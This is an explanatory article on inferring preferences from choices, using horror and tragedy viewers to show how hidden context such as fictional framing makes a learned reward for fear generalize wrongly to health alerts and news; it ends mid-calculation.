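# Learning preferences from choices of horror and tragedy: how context limits what the choices show

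## Inferring what people want from what they choose

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates what people want from what they do. A machine that serves someone needs a goal, but most human goals are hard to write down, so researchers have the machine infer the goal from evidence such as the routes a driver takes, the answers a reader prefers or the films a viewer picks. The estimate is usually a reward function, a rule that gives every situation or outcome a number, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. The machine then acts to collect as much reward as it can.

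Distressing content is a difficult case for this method. The term covers films, books, games, images and news that reliably cause fear, grief, disgust or similar feelings. Many people pay to see horror films and reread novels that make them cry, yet few of them want to be frightened on the walk home or to lose someone they love. A record of their choices shows that they picked the frightening film, but it may not show what made the fright welcome.

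### Reward functions, features and weights

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem, gave three algorithms for it, and identified its main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to that set, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates with a rule of thumb, preferring the reward function that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from worse alternatives. An inferred reward function therefore depends partly on the data and partly on the rule used to choose it.

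Most methods narrow the search by building the reward out of features. A feature is a measurable property of a situation, and its weight is the amount of reward that one unit of it adds or takes away. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. Their features included whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. The reward of a situation is the sum of each feature times its weight:

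R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Here each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. The designer supplies the list of features and the algorithm searches for the weights. Under this assumption, the driver's total reward depends only on how much of each feature the driving produces over time, so two styles of driving that produce the same totals are equally good, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a style that matches the expert's totals. They proved that this style performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, but acknowledged that the algorithm may never recover the true weights. If the true reward also depends on something missing from the list, their bound on how far the style falls short of the expert's grows with the size of the missing part.

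They add in a footnote that the "true" reward of a driver is perhaps just personal happiness. That is easy to state in English but hard to express in terms of things a machine can register. The same problem comes up with films, because a machine can register a genre label or a click far more easily than what watching the film was like for the viewer.

Inferring a reward is harder than copying what the person did, but copying fails as soon as circumstances change. Traffic is different on every trip, so a car that replays an expert's steering will crash. Abbeel and Ng describe the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and transfer remains the usual argument for IRL. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast between a copied policy, which stays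 tied to its training conditions, and a reward, which can in principle guide behaviour in conditions nobody demonstrated.

The transfer has limits. Villin and colleagues explain that demonstrations from one fixed environment only partly determine the reward, because some changes to the reward, such as changing it for a situation nobody can reach there, leave behaviour in that environment unchanged. Earlier work had shown that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where to watch the expert next, and their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested. Their environments differ in how actions lead to outcomes, for example because an object has a different friction or mass. The expert's reward function stays the same throughout, and the learner knows the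 features from the start.

### Choices as evidence about reward

Demonstrations are only one kind of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave a general account that also covers comparisons, physical corrections, spoken instructions and switching a robot off. They argue that in each case the person picks approximately the best option from a set. To interpret the behaviour, a machine needs to know the set of options and have a way of translating each option into outcomes it can score, which they call the grounding. When someone hits the off switch, for instance, the options are to press it or do nothing. Pressing translates into the robot stopping where it is, and doing nothing translates into the robot carrying on, so the machine can infer that the person rates stopping higher.

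"Approximately the best" has an exact meaning in their account. The probability of a choice rises exponentially with its reward:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. They choose at random when β = 0 and almost always pick the best option when β is large. After each observed choice, the learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It multiplies its earlier confidence in each candidate reward function by the probability of the choice under that function, then rescales the results to sum to one.

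Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine can get a person's options wrong when nobody has shown it what they were, and that its inference then suffers. They had robots in mind, but the same problem arises with streaming menus. Suppose all ten titles on a menu are horror films. The viewer's click shows which film appealed most, but almost nothing about whether the viewer prefers horror to comedy, except that the viewer did not close the application. A learner that assumes the viewer searched the whole catalogue will treat the same click as evidence of a preference for horror.

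If choices can be imperfect, a person may want something other than what they choose. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treated IRL as a case of the older statistical problem of finding out which events a decision maker prefers and by how much. In their experiments they recovered an agent's preferences accurately even when the agent pursued them badly, and then computed behaviour that served those preferences better than the agent's own. An assistant to somebody who keeps missing the train would ideally do the same. But a learner may also discount a choice as a mistake, and whether it is right to do so depends on its prior assumptions about the person.

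### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

In today's language models, the learned reward function is usually a reward model, which scores outcomes or responses and which developers usually train on pairwise human choices. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, explain why developers need one. Writing text has almost all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem: the situation is the text so far, an action adds the next word or piece of a word, and the result is the longer text. The reward is missing because there is no external signal that, for example, a summary was helpful. Developers must therefore build the reward from human data, which Sun and van der Schaar treat as a form of IRL.

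The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. This is now one part of a longer training process, alongside methods that reward answers a computer can check. Questions of taste in fiction have no such answers, so the evidence has to come from human preferences. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and a response into a single number. Lambert notes that reward modelling and IRL have the same broad aim, but that their implementations differ so much that people often treat them as separate fields.

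To get from choices to numbers, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the probability of choosing A over B is the logistic function of the difference in their values:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is Jeon and colleagues' formula with two options and β = 1. Suppose a horror film is worth 1 to a viewer and a quiet film is worth 0. The difference is 1, so the viewer picks the horror film with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

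A learner uses the formula in reverse, inferring values from choices. If the viewer picks horror over the quiet film 73 times in 100, the difference in value that fits best is about 1. In practice, a computer adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing the sum of a penalty for each choice, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. With a difference of 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the viewer picks horror and 1.31 when the viewer picks the quiet film. A few choices can change the learner's beliefs considerably. If it starts with equal odds that horror is worth 1 more or 1 less than the quiet film to this viewer, one choice of horror raises its confidence that the viewer prefers horror from 50% to 73%, and three in a row raise it to 95%.

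Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction. A thousand film choices can therefore show that a viewer prefers one film to another, but not that either is good for the viewer. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen and on the behaviour it leads to, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of value. It presents the formula as a local approximation to a complicated process and does not claim that human values form a single scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), one number captures them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and each comparison is independent of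 the others and unaffected by who is judging. The guide says that real preferences often break these assumptions. Lambert thinks the formula has lasted because it often works well anyway.

### Valence, arousal and context

Films also cause feelings, which psychologists commonly describe by valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense or activated it is). Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, asked 36 students to sort 28 words for emotions into eight categories and used their answers to place the words around a circle, with pleasure running left to right and arousal bottom to top. "Afraid" landed in the unpleasant, high-arousal quarter, and "sad" landed among the unpleasant words with low arousal. Horror and tragedy therefore both cause unpleasant feelings, but these feelings differ a good deal in arousal.

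Valence and arousal both have bodily signs. *The circumplex model of affect* (Posner, Russell and Peterson, 2005) reviews studies in which activity in the muscle that draws the brows together rose as people rated their feelings more unpleasant, while skin conductance rose with arousal. A machine could therefore estimate valence without asking people how they feel. But a reward function describes what a person wants rather than how they feel, and someone can want an experience that includes an unpleasant feeling, such as fear on a ghost train.

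Much of what a choice shows about a person's preferences depends on context, meaning the facts about a situation that change how much the person values a feature of it. Examples include whether a threat is fictional and whether the person can make it stop. Posner and colleagues hold that surroundings help shape the emotion itself, because people experience fear when they interpret a bodily state in light of what set it off. A separate claim is that the value of fear to a person, even when the fear is real, can depend on where it comes from.

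### An example viewer

A constructed viewer makes this concrete. Let f = 1 if an option is frightening and f = 0 if it is not. Let c = 1 if the option is fiction that the viewer chose and can stop, and c = 0 otherwise. The viewer's true reward is

R = −2f + 3fc

Fear has a weight of −2. The product fc equals 1 only when a frightening option is also chosen fiction, and it adds 3. Fear is therefore worth +1 in a chosen film and −2 anywhere else.

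| Option | f | c | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet film the viewer chose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Horror film the viewer chose | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Calmly worded health alert | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frightening health alert | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the viewer a 73% chance of picking the horror film over the quiet one and a 12% chance of picking the frightening alert over the calm one. These choices are consistent because both follow from a single reward function, which has the standard form of weighted features if the product fc counts as a feature. Here c stands in for something psychologically more complex, including the protective frame, a state of mind in which a person feels a threat but knows it cannot harm them.

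Suppose the viewer has an assistant that recommends films, chooses the wording of health alerts and selects the morning's news. It has learned only from film choices. It does not know the formula for R, and c is hidden context, meaning that c affected every choice but nobody recorded it.

Because the viewer keeps choosing frightening films, the assistant might conclude that the viewer likes fear. It then writes an alarming reminder about a blood test and puts the grimmest story at the top of the news. This is overgeneralization, which means applying a preference learned in one context to others where the person does not hold it. Each alarming alert gives the viewer −2, while a calm one would have given 0.

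A different assistant might rely on the viewer's feelings instead of their choices. It uses a valence-based proxy, a reward signal that scores an experience by how pleasant the resulting feelings are, whether measured or predicted. Fear is unpleasant, so every horror film scores badly, and the assistant treats the viewer's choice as a mistake it should correct. Its health alerts are calm, but it recommends only quiet films, so the viewer, who wanted to be scared for two hours, gets 0 instead of +1.

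## Why people choose fear and grief in fiction

The example viewer gains from fear in a chosen film and loses from it everywhere else. Philosophers have long puzzled over how anyone comes to have such preferences. David Hume wrote in *Of Tragedy* (1757) that spectators of a well-written tragedy take "an unaccountable pleasure" in sorrow, terror and anxiety, although these feelings are unpleasant in themselves. He observed that the more a play distresses its audience, the more they enjoy it, and that the play ends as soon as the distress does. Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of tragedy, and they call its counterpart for frightening and disgusting works the paradox of horror.

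In *Art and Negative Affect*, Smuts (2009) breaks the puzzle into three claims that cannot all be true: people pursue only pleasant experiences and avoid painful ones, some art is painful to experience, and people pursue that art anyway. Smuts rejects the first claim. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not after pleasure, and neither is somebody who spends years on a frustrating project because it matters to them. Rejecting this claim removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why people want painful art at all, or why they accept painful feelings more readily from art than from the rest of their lives.

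A system that learns from film choices and then acts in other settings needs an account of how viewers feel about fear outside fiction. Theories that give the same explanation for why a viewer chose a horror film can still differ on how much that viewer would like or dislike being frightened in real life.

### What each explanation implies outside fiction

Hume argued that artistry converts distress into pleasure. The beauty of the writing produces a stronger feeling than the sorrow and terror, and turns them into parts of a pleasant whole. The same events would simply upset the audience if they happened in front of them. On this view, real fear is normally bad for the viewer because real events lack this artistry. But news reports of real events can be well written, so an assistant that followed Hume might fill the morning's news with beautifully written accounts of disasters.

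Critics complain that Hume never explains how the conversion works. Smuts instead objects that viewers often come out of a well-made film describing it as depressing or terrifying. His example is *Don't Look Now* (1973), in which a father who has lost his daughter turns out to have foresight, but foresees only his own death. The film's beauty adds to its gloom.

The philosopher of art Noël Carroll argues that audiences put up with fear and disgust because these come with a story they enjoy, in which they find out what the monster is and how the characters might confront it. If Carroll is right, fear is equally bad for the viewer in every context, and a helpful assistant would look for a film with the same story and no fright. But science fiction offers strange creatures and puzzles with much less fear and disgust, and horror fans do not all switch to it. Smuts adds that people compensate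 for defects, whereas admirers of a devastating film count the devastation among its merits.

Some explanations apply mainly to grief. Susan Feagin, whose theory Smuts also reviews, suggests that audiences pity Oedipus and are then pleased to be the kind of people who can feel pity. Pity for a real neighbour should bring the same pleasure, so her theory does not by itself explain why people prefer to get that pleasure from plays. Another popular idea, catharsis, holds that tragedy purges painful feelings. Smuts replies that people often leave the theatre weeping and depressed, and that many listeners play sad songs to feel their sadness more intensely.

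Andrade and Cohen (2007), in *On the Consumption of Negative Feelings*, sort older psychological explanations into two groups. According to one group, intensity models, fans of frightening things feel little or no fear and enjoy the excitement. Some fans may be less sensitive to threat by temperament, while others have grown used to it. In a study of parachutists, novices' fear climbed until they jumped, whereas experienced jumpers' fear peaked early in the day and was below its normal level just before the jump. Andrade and Cohen point out that growing used to a threat cannot explain why anyone jumps the first time.

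Under an intensity model, how a horror fan values real fear depends on why films don't frighten them. A fan who has only got used to films may still find a real threat terrifying, while one who rarely feels fear anywhere may not mind an alarming message. An assistant that generalized from film choices to health alerts would therefore do less harm to the second fan.

In aftermath models, the reward is the relief viewers feel when the threat ends. Their bodies are still aroused, and they experience the leftover arousal as joy. Some versions also require a happy ending. Real threats end too, so relief does not require fiction. On this account, a false alarm about a blood test, corrected an hour later, would give the patient the same reward as a horror film, and an assistant could please people by frightening and then reassuring them. Few patients would be grateful for such a scare, which is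 one reason to doubt that relief is the whole explanation.

Andrade and Cohen argue that both groups of models wrongly assume that people cannot feel good and bad at once. Earlier researchers had found coactivation, which means feeling positive and negative emotions at the same time, in people who had just watched the film *Life Is Beautiful*, were moving out of their student rooms or were graduating. Coactivation alone does not explain when fear will come with pleasure. To explain that, Andrade and Cohen borrow the idea of the protective frame from the psychologist Michael Apter. He described three kinds, in which a person trusts their own skill to handle a danger, is at a safe distance from it, or watches it without taking part.

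Real fear outside any protective frame is still bad for the person. But Apter developed the idea of a protective frame for dangerous sports, and a skilled climber can have one on a real cliff. The boundary that matters for the reward may therefore not be the one between fiction and fact.

The Distancing-Embracing model, a psychological theory of art, starts from the premise that negative feelings hold attention and stay in memory, which are effects artists want. Knowing that something is art, a representation or fiction keeps these feelings at a distance. For the audience to get something from the feelings, the model requires this distance and at least one of five other ingredients: a movement between good and bad feelings, a mixed emotion such as being moved, the beauty of the work, a search for meaning, or the expectations that come with a genre, such as the happy ending of a fairy tale.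 Distance alone is not enough. Viewers of a gruesome workplace safety film know that the injured worker is an actor, but they may still get nothing from being horrified.

In *Enjoyably Horrifying*, Studt (2025) objects that earlier theories equate fear's negative valence with unpleasantness. Studt instead defines valence by whether a person evaluates something as good or bad for their interests. Under this definition, fear is always aversive because it involves perceiving something as a threat, but it need not be unpleasant, and people can enjoy it in the safe, controlled setting of a horror story. Fear of a real threat has a different value because the threat does bear on their interests.

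Smuts defends a rich experience theory, which holds that people want intense experiences for reasons other than pleasure, and that the painful feeling is part of what makes the experience worth having. People turn to art because real terror and grief usually come with serious risks to themselves or to people they love. On this account, they avoid real fear because of the danger. But an assistant's alarming wording does not make a blood test any more dangerous, so the theory oddly implies that the patient might get a rich experience at no extra risk. However, Smuts also mentions control and the chance to reflect, and an unrequested alert offers little of either.

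The table translates these explanations into reward functions, which the theorists did not write themselves. As before, f = 1 if an option is frightening. The last column gives the value that alarming wording adds to a health alert about a real problem.

| Explanation | Constructed reward | Added by alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| Artistry converts fear | −2f + 3fe, where e = 1 if the telling is artful | −2 |
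| Fear is the price of a story | −2f + 3s, where s = 1 if there is a story to follow | −2 |
| Fans feel little fear | a − 2f, where a is pleasant excitement and f is near 0 for fans | Between −2 and +1, depending on how much fear the person feels |
| Relief is the reward | −2f + 3r, where r = 1 if relief follows | −2, or +1 if good news follows |
| A protective frame lets pleasure accompany fear | −2f + 3fc, where c = 1 inside the frame | −2 |
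| Distance makes fear usable | −2f + 3fdm, where d = 1 if there is distance and m = 1 if the work puts the fear to use | −2 |
| Fear is aversive but not always unpleasant | f − 3ft, where t = 1 if the threat affects the person's interests | −2 |
| Fear is part of a rich experience | f − 3k, where k = 1 if there is real danger | +1 |

Every formula gives the horror film +1 and the quiet film 0, so a long record of choices between such films fits all of them equally well. Ng and Russell identified this ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. More choices of the same kind would not remove it, but evidence about what people feel during the films can rule out some explanations.

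### Fans and avoiders watching the same film

Andrade and Cohen ran four experiments in which they showed the same frightening scenes to students who watched horror films at least once a month (fans) and students who watched them at most once a year (avoiders). The students thought the study was about film preferences in general. Afterwards, they watched five minutes of the comedy *Friends* to cheer them up.

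In the first experiment, 87 students watched a short documentary and then about ten minutes of *The Exorcist* or *Salem's Lot*. Before and after the horror clip, they filled in a standard questionnaire that scores positive and negative feelings separately from 1 to 5.

| | Negative before | Negative after | Positive before | Positive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 1.45 | 2.34 | 2.10 | 2.62 |
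| Avoiders | 1.25 | 2.49 | 2.19 | 2.16 |

Negative feelings rose in both groups, and Andrade and Cohen could not detect a difference between the groups afterwards, which counts against the idea that fans feel little fear. Only the fans' positive feelings rose, and they had risen while the fans' negative feelings were still high, which counts against the simplest version of the relief theory. But the students answered after the clip had ended, so relief might have contributed. The questionnaire also counts words such as "excited" as positive, so it may partly have measured arousal.

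Experiment 2 dealt with both problems. In it, 75 students watched a roughly four-minute scene from *Salem's Lot*, in which a noise upstairs leads to an encounter with a ghost, followed by 27 seconds of two people chatting outside a shop. Throughout, they moved a button on a grid with fear along one side and happiness along the other, each from 0 to 100, and a computer recorded its position every three seconds. When the quiet scene began, average fear fell from 51.6 to 18.1, equally in both groups. The avoiders' happiness then rose from 2.4 to 15.0, while the fans' barely changed, from 10.6 to 10.7.

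The people who stay away from horror films gained the most from the relief, while fans were already as happy during the ghost scene as after it. This suggests that fans did not come for the relief. Relief may still matter in other cases. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, Martin's (2019) review of the research, describes an early study in which viewers appreciated suspenseful programmes more when the ending resolved the suspense, although unresolved suspense was also popular. But many people feel anxious rather than relieved after a horror film. In another study in the review, researchers read 530 students' papers about their experiences of frightening films, and about 46% reported disturbed sleep and 75% anxiety.

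Andrade and Cohen also looked at how fear and happiness changed together over time. A correlation runs from −1, when one quantity always falls as the other rises, to +1, when they rise and fall together. The correlation between average fear and average happiness was −0.60 for avoiders and +0.36 for fans, so the fans as a group were happier at the more frightening moments. The result was weaker when they calculated a separate correlation for each student. The fans' correlations were higher than the avoiders', but neither group's average differed reliably from zero. The experiment included only about 21 fans, and some students said the grid distracted them from the film.

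Experiment 3A used a simpler scale and left out the quiet scene. Each of its 81 students reported either fear or happiness, never both. Fear averaged 45.0 for fans and 53.0 for avoiders, a difference that could easily be chance. Happiness averaged 28.0 for fans and 3.8 for avoiders. Over the course of the scene, the correlation between the two feelings was +0.89 for fans and −0.47 for avoiders. Fans as a group were happiest when the film was most frightening. But the correlation compares the fear of some fans with the happiness of other fans at the same moments, so it cannot show that any one fan felt both.

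Experiment 3B tested the protective frame by repeating 3A with 83 students. The only change was that the students read short biographies of the actors before the scene and had photographs of the two main actors, including the one who played the ghost, beside the screen during it. The photographs were there to remind them that both actors were playing a part.

| | Fear in 3A | Fear in 3B, with reminders | Happiness in 3A | Happiness in 3B, with reminders |
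|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 45.0 | 35.7 | 28.0 | 21.0 |
| Avoiders | 53.0 | 45.3 | 3.8 | 17.4 |

With the reminders, avoiders reported far more happiness and only a little less fear, and they were no longer detectably less happy than the fans. Their correlation between fear and happiness went from −0.47 to +0.64. (A figure caption swaps the two groups' correlations, which would make the second value +0.46, still positive.) The avoiders could evidently feel some pleasure alongside the fear once something distanced them from the danger. Andrade and Cohen think fans have already learned to distance themselves, so the reminders added little for them.

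This is the most direct evidence in the study that context changes the value of fear, but it has several weaknesses. The evidence comes from comparing two separate experiments with different students, so more than the reminders may have differed. Each experiment had four groups of about 20 people, so the averages are imprecise. Andrade and Cohen acknowledge that the photographs may have changed what the students were watching as well as how they interpreted it. For example, a ghost may be funnier when shown next to a portrait of the actor who plays it. They were also concerned that fans might exaggerate their enjoyment to justify their taste, although this would not explain the change in the avoiders.

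The evidence against the intensity models is also incomplete. Fans reported slightly less fear or negative feeling than avoiders in experiments 1, 3A and 3B, and the groups may have been too small to detect a moderate difference. Martin's review also links lower fearfulness to greater enjoyment of horror. The experiments do rule out the strong claim that fans are not frightened, since a fear rating of 45 out of 100 is substantial.

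Andrade and Cohen also used the data from experiment 2 for a small test of Hume's idea of conversion. If fear turns into happiness, then fear at one moment should predict happiness at the next moment better than it predicts happiness at the same moment. They found no such difference, but their readings were three seconds apart, and a conversion might happen faster than that.

All four experiments measured feelings, and none offered the avoiders another horror film to see whether they would now choose one. The reminders made fear more enjoyable, so it is reasonable to infer that they raised the reward of a frightening film. But even with the reminders, the avoiders reported much more fear than happiness, and they might still have preferred *Friends*.

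### How much fear people enjoy

Real fear comes in degrees, whereas the viewer in the constructed example is either frightened or not, and the value of fear does not rise steadily with the amount. Andersen, Schjoedt and colleagues (2020, *Playing With Fear*) studied 110 visitors aged 12 to 57 at a haunted house. The visitors wore heart monitors, and cameras filmed them at the most frightening points. The attraction was in Denmark and used live actors, including zombies who burst out of a staircase and a man in a pig's head who chased people with a chainsaw (Warren, 2020, *Not too scary, not too tame*). Afterwards the visitors rated their fear and enjoyment at three of these scares.

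Visitors' enjoyment rose with fear up to about 6 on a scale from 0 to 9, then fell. Similarly, they enjoyed themselves most when their heart rate fluctuated moderately from one few-second interval to the next, and less when it fluctuated very little or a great deal. It is still unknown why enjoyment drops at high levels of fear. Warren suggests that people may be overwhelmed, dislike the physical signs of intense fear, or stop recognizing that they are safe. If the last explanation is right, very intense fear breaks the protective frame, so intensity and distance are not separate influences.

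An inverted U is a problem for any learner that gives fear a single weight. In a constructed example, the reward is R = f − f²/12, where f now runs from 0 to 9. A mild film with f = 3 is worth 2.25, a moderate one with f = 6 is worth 3, and an extreme one with f = 9 is worth 2.25. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the viewer picks the moderate film over the mild one 68% of the time. A learner trained only on these choices, and assuming that reward rises in a straight line with fear, predicts that the viewer will also pick the extreme film over the moderate one 68% of the time. The true figure is 32%, so the learner is wrong even about choices between horror films.

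The best level of fear also differs between people. *The Psychologist* describes a 2016 study at the haunted house in which some of the 280 visitors tried to frighten themselves as much as possible and the others tried to limit their fear. The first group felt much more fear, but the two groups were equally satisfied. *Recreational Fear 101*, an essay by Grønbæk and Munk-Hansen from the Danish laboratory that ran these studies, calls the first kind of visitor adrenaline junkies and the second white knucklers. White knucklers do not enjoy intense fear and sometimes have nightmares later, but they feel that they learn something about themselves. A third type, the dark copers, report that horror films help them manage anxiety and low mood. People can therefore buy the same ticket for different reasons, and the purchase does not show which reason a buyer had.

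Fear and disgust also affect enjoyment differently. In *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation of horror film scenes* (Kiss, Deak and colleagues, 2024), 558 people rated ten horror clips, each 20 to 30 seconds long. People who found the clips more frightening tended to enjoy them more, and people who found them more disgusting tended to enjoy them less. On average, scenes of ghosts and spirits were the most frightening and the most enjoyable, while gory scenes were the most disgusting and the least enjoyable. A learner with a single feature for "distressing" would merge two feelings that have opposite relationships to enjoyment.

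Sensation seeking, the taste for new and intense experiences that intensity models often rely on, did not predict enjoyment once Kiss and colleagues controlled for the other measures. Martin found a positive but inconsistent link across the literature. Morbid curiosity, an interest in unpleasant subjects such as violence and death, did predict enjoyment in Kiss and colleagues' study. They recruited through film groups on social media, and about four in five participants already watched horror, so the results describe people who mostly like it. Their statistical model fitted only straight lines, so it could not have detected the drop in enjoyment that Andersen and colleagues found at high levels of fear.

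### The same picture as art and as fact

Films differ from real life in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of knowing that something is art. Experiments with photographs isolate it better, because researchers can change a picture's description without changing the picture. Kirk, Lilleholt and Freedberg (2020), in *Cognitive framing modulates emotional processing through dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and ventrolateral prefrontal cortex networks*, showed 39 people the same 80 photographs, half disturbing and half neutral, while scanning their brains. They told 19 people that contemporary art museums had exhibited the pictures and 20 that the pictures showed real events.

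After the scan, everyone rated how frightening each picture was, and the two groups' ratings did not differ detectably. Activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in responding to threats, rose more steeply with a person's fear ratings in the documentary group than in the art group. In the art group, activity in a region at the front of the brain that helps to control emotion followed the ratings more closely. Kirk and colleagues conclude that believing a picture is art engages this control and dampens the automatic response to threat.

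This is suggestive evidence from a small study. Kirk and colleagues found that the groups differed only in how brain activity tracked the ratings, not in average activity. They also describe an earlier study by Gerger, Leder and Kremer that found a clearer effect on experience. People in that study reacted less intensely to very unpleasant pictures, and judged them more positively, when the researchers presented them as art.

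The studies had mixed results on whether such framing reduces fear or disgust itself. Gerger and colleagues found weaker feelings, Kirk and colleagues found no difference in ratings, and in Andrade and Cohen's experiments the avoiders' fear fell, but the drop could be due to chance. For preference learning, these differences matter less than the shared finding that people can respond differently to the same image because of what they believe about it. A reward model that receives only the image cannot represent this difference, because the belief is hidden context.

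### Context a system could observe

The evidence supports making a learned preference for distressing content depend on five variables: fictional status, control, distance, intensity and company. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others, and a machine could record some more fully than others.

Fictional status is the easiest to observe, since a streaming catalogue already separates dramas from documentaries. The picture studies show why the system should use this label rather than infer fictional status from how real the images look. Another reason is that participants in the study by Kiss and colleagues enjoyed scenes more when they seemed more real, so a realistic look can add to the pleasure as long as viewers know they are watching fiction. True crime programmes and dramas about actual murders are harder cases, because the label does not establish what the viewer believes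 or cares about.

Control means that the person chose the experience and can end it. John Morreall, a philosopher whose theory Smuts reviews, argues that this is why fear is easier to bear in art. Smuts cites experiments in which people tolerated much more pressure on a finger when they could say when it should stop. He also imagines a roller coaster that stops being fun when it starts again without letting anyone off. But control does not create the enjoyment. Berys Gaut, in *The Paradox of Horror*, objects that many people can control their response to a horror film and still dislike it. Viewers also can't end the sadness of a melodrama by walking out. None of the horror experiments above varied whether viewers could stop, so the case that control matters rests on pain research and argument. A system can record some signs of control, such as whether the viewer pressed play or the next title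 started automatically, and whether there was a stop button, but it can't detect that a teenager stayed to the end because leaving would have been embarrassing.

Distance is the psychological part of the protective frame, and Andrade and Cohen's reminders give it the best experimental support. They also describe a study by Hemenover and Schimmack in which people watched a film clip either from the protagonist's point of view or as an outside observer. The observers were more likely to feel disgust and amusement together. But distance exists in the viewer's mind, so it can vanish even when the show, the setting and the viewer's ability to stop watching stay the same. For example, a woman who has enjoyed hospital dramas for years may find them unbearable the day after her father goes into intensive care. The system can't detect the reason unless she tells it about her father.

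Intensity is strictly an amount of fear and not a fact about the surroundings, but it belongs on the list because it changes what each further bit of fear is worth. A system can estimate it from surprisingly little. Dubourg and Scrivner (2025), in *Vulnerability and the computational logic of fear*, gave a language model nothing but the titles and release years of 691 films. The model rated how dangerous the hero and the villain were, how constantly the threat was present, and how hostile the setting was. Dubourg and Scrivner combined the ratings into an index of the hero's vulnerability:

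vulnerability = (danger of the villain / danger of the hero) × hostility of the setting × presence of the threat

A classifier that used the index and its parts ranked a randomly chosen horror film above a randomly chosen non-horror film about 89% of the time. Horror films with a higher index also produced higher average heart rates in viewers. So a machine can predict roughly how frightening a film will be for an average audience. To learn how much fear a particular viewer enjoys most, it also needs examples of that viewer turning down films that are too frightening and films that are too tame.

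Grønbæk and Munk-Hansen report that in a 2013 survey of 500 Danes, 47% liked some kind of horror, 21% did not enjoy it at all, and 32% enjoyed it only in certain contexts, for example with friends but never alone. A later survey of about a thousand Americans gave similar results. For nearly a third of the Danish sample, then, whether they like horror depends on the circumstances, which streaming services rarely have on record. When friends watch on one person's account, the record looks the same as if that person had watched alone, so the system may recommend another horror film for a night alone to a viewer who would enjoy it only with friends.

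## How film choices become a general taste for fear

A streaming service that has no record of who was in the room can explain a choice only by what it did record, such as how frightening the film was. This is how the assistant in the constructed example comes to write alarming health alerts. The mistake can happen even when there is plenty of data and the model fits every film choice as well as any model could.

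### A learner that sees only fear

The viewer's true reward is still R = −2f + 3fc, so fear is worth +1 in a chosen film and −2 anywhere else. Suppose the learner has only the feature f and must find the weight w in R = wf. Every recorded choice is between a frightening film and a quiet one, and the viewer picked the frightening film 73% of the time. The best fit under the Bradley-Terry model is therefore w = 1, which is correct for chosen films.

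The assistant then has to write a reminder about a blood test. The alarming version has f = 1 and the calm version has f = 0, so the difference in score is again 1, and the learner predicts that the viewer will prefer the alarming version 73% of the time. The true difference is −2, so the viewer actually prefers it 12% of the time. The assistant does even worse than the 73% suggests, because it picks the option with the highest score and so uses the alarming wording every time.

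More film choices make the learner's estimate of w more precise, but its prediction about health alerts remains just as wrong. A 95% confidence interval for w runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.4 after 100 choices, and from 0.96 to 1.04 after 10,000.

Adding the right feature to the list is not enough either. Suppose the designer includes fc, so that the learner fits R = af + bfc. Since c = 1 in every film choice, f and fc are always equal, and only the sum a + b affects the learner's predictions about film choices. The true weights, a = −2 and b = 3, add up to 1, but so do 1 and 0, and 5 and −4. The last pair would mean that the viewer strongly likes real danger. Ng and Russell described this degeneracy. Many fitting procedures break such ties by favoring small weights. Here that gives a = b = 0.5, which predicts that the viewer will choose the alarming alert 62% of the time.

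A learner can safely ignore context that adds the same amount to the value of every option. If film evenings added 3 to every option, the 3 would cancel when the learner subtracted one score from the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make this point about language models in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), and argue that context rarely cancels this way. For example, people want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so the type of task changes how much a given degree of concision is worth. Fear is similar, because c changes the value of the frightening option but not the quiet one.

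### Pooling films with other choices

A developer might hope to fix the problem by collecting choices from the rest of the viewer's life. Suppose 80% of the record now consists of film choices and 20% of choices between alarming and calm alerts or news, but the record doesn't show which is which. The frightening option wins

0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.119 = 0.609

or 61% of all comparisons. The best single weight is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.609 / 0.391) = 0.44.

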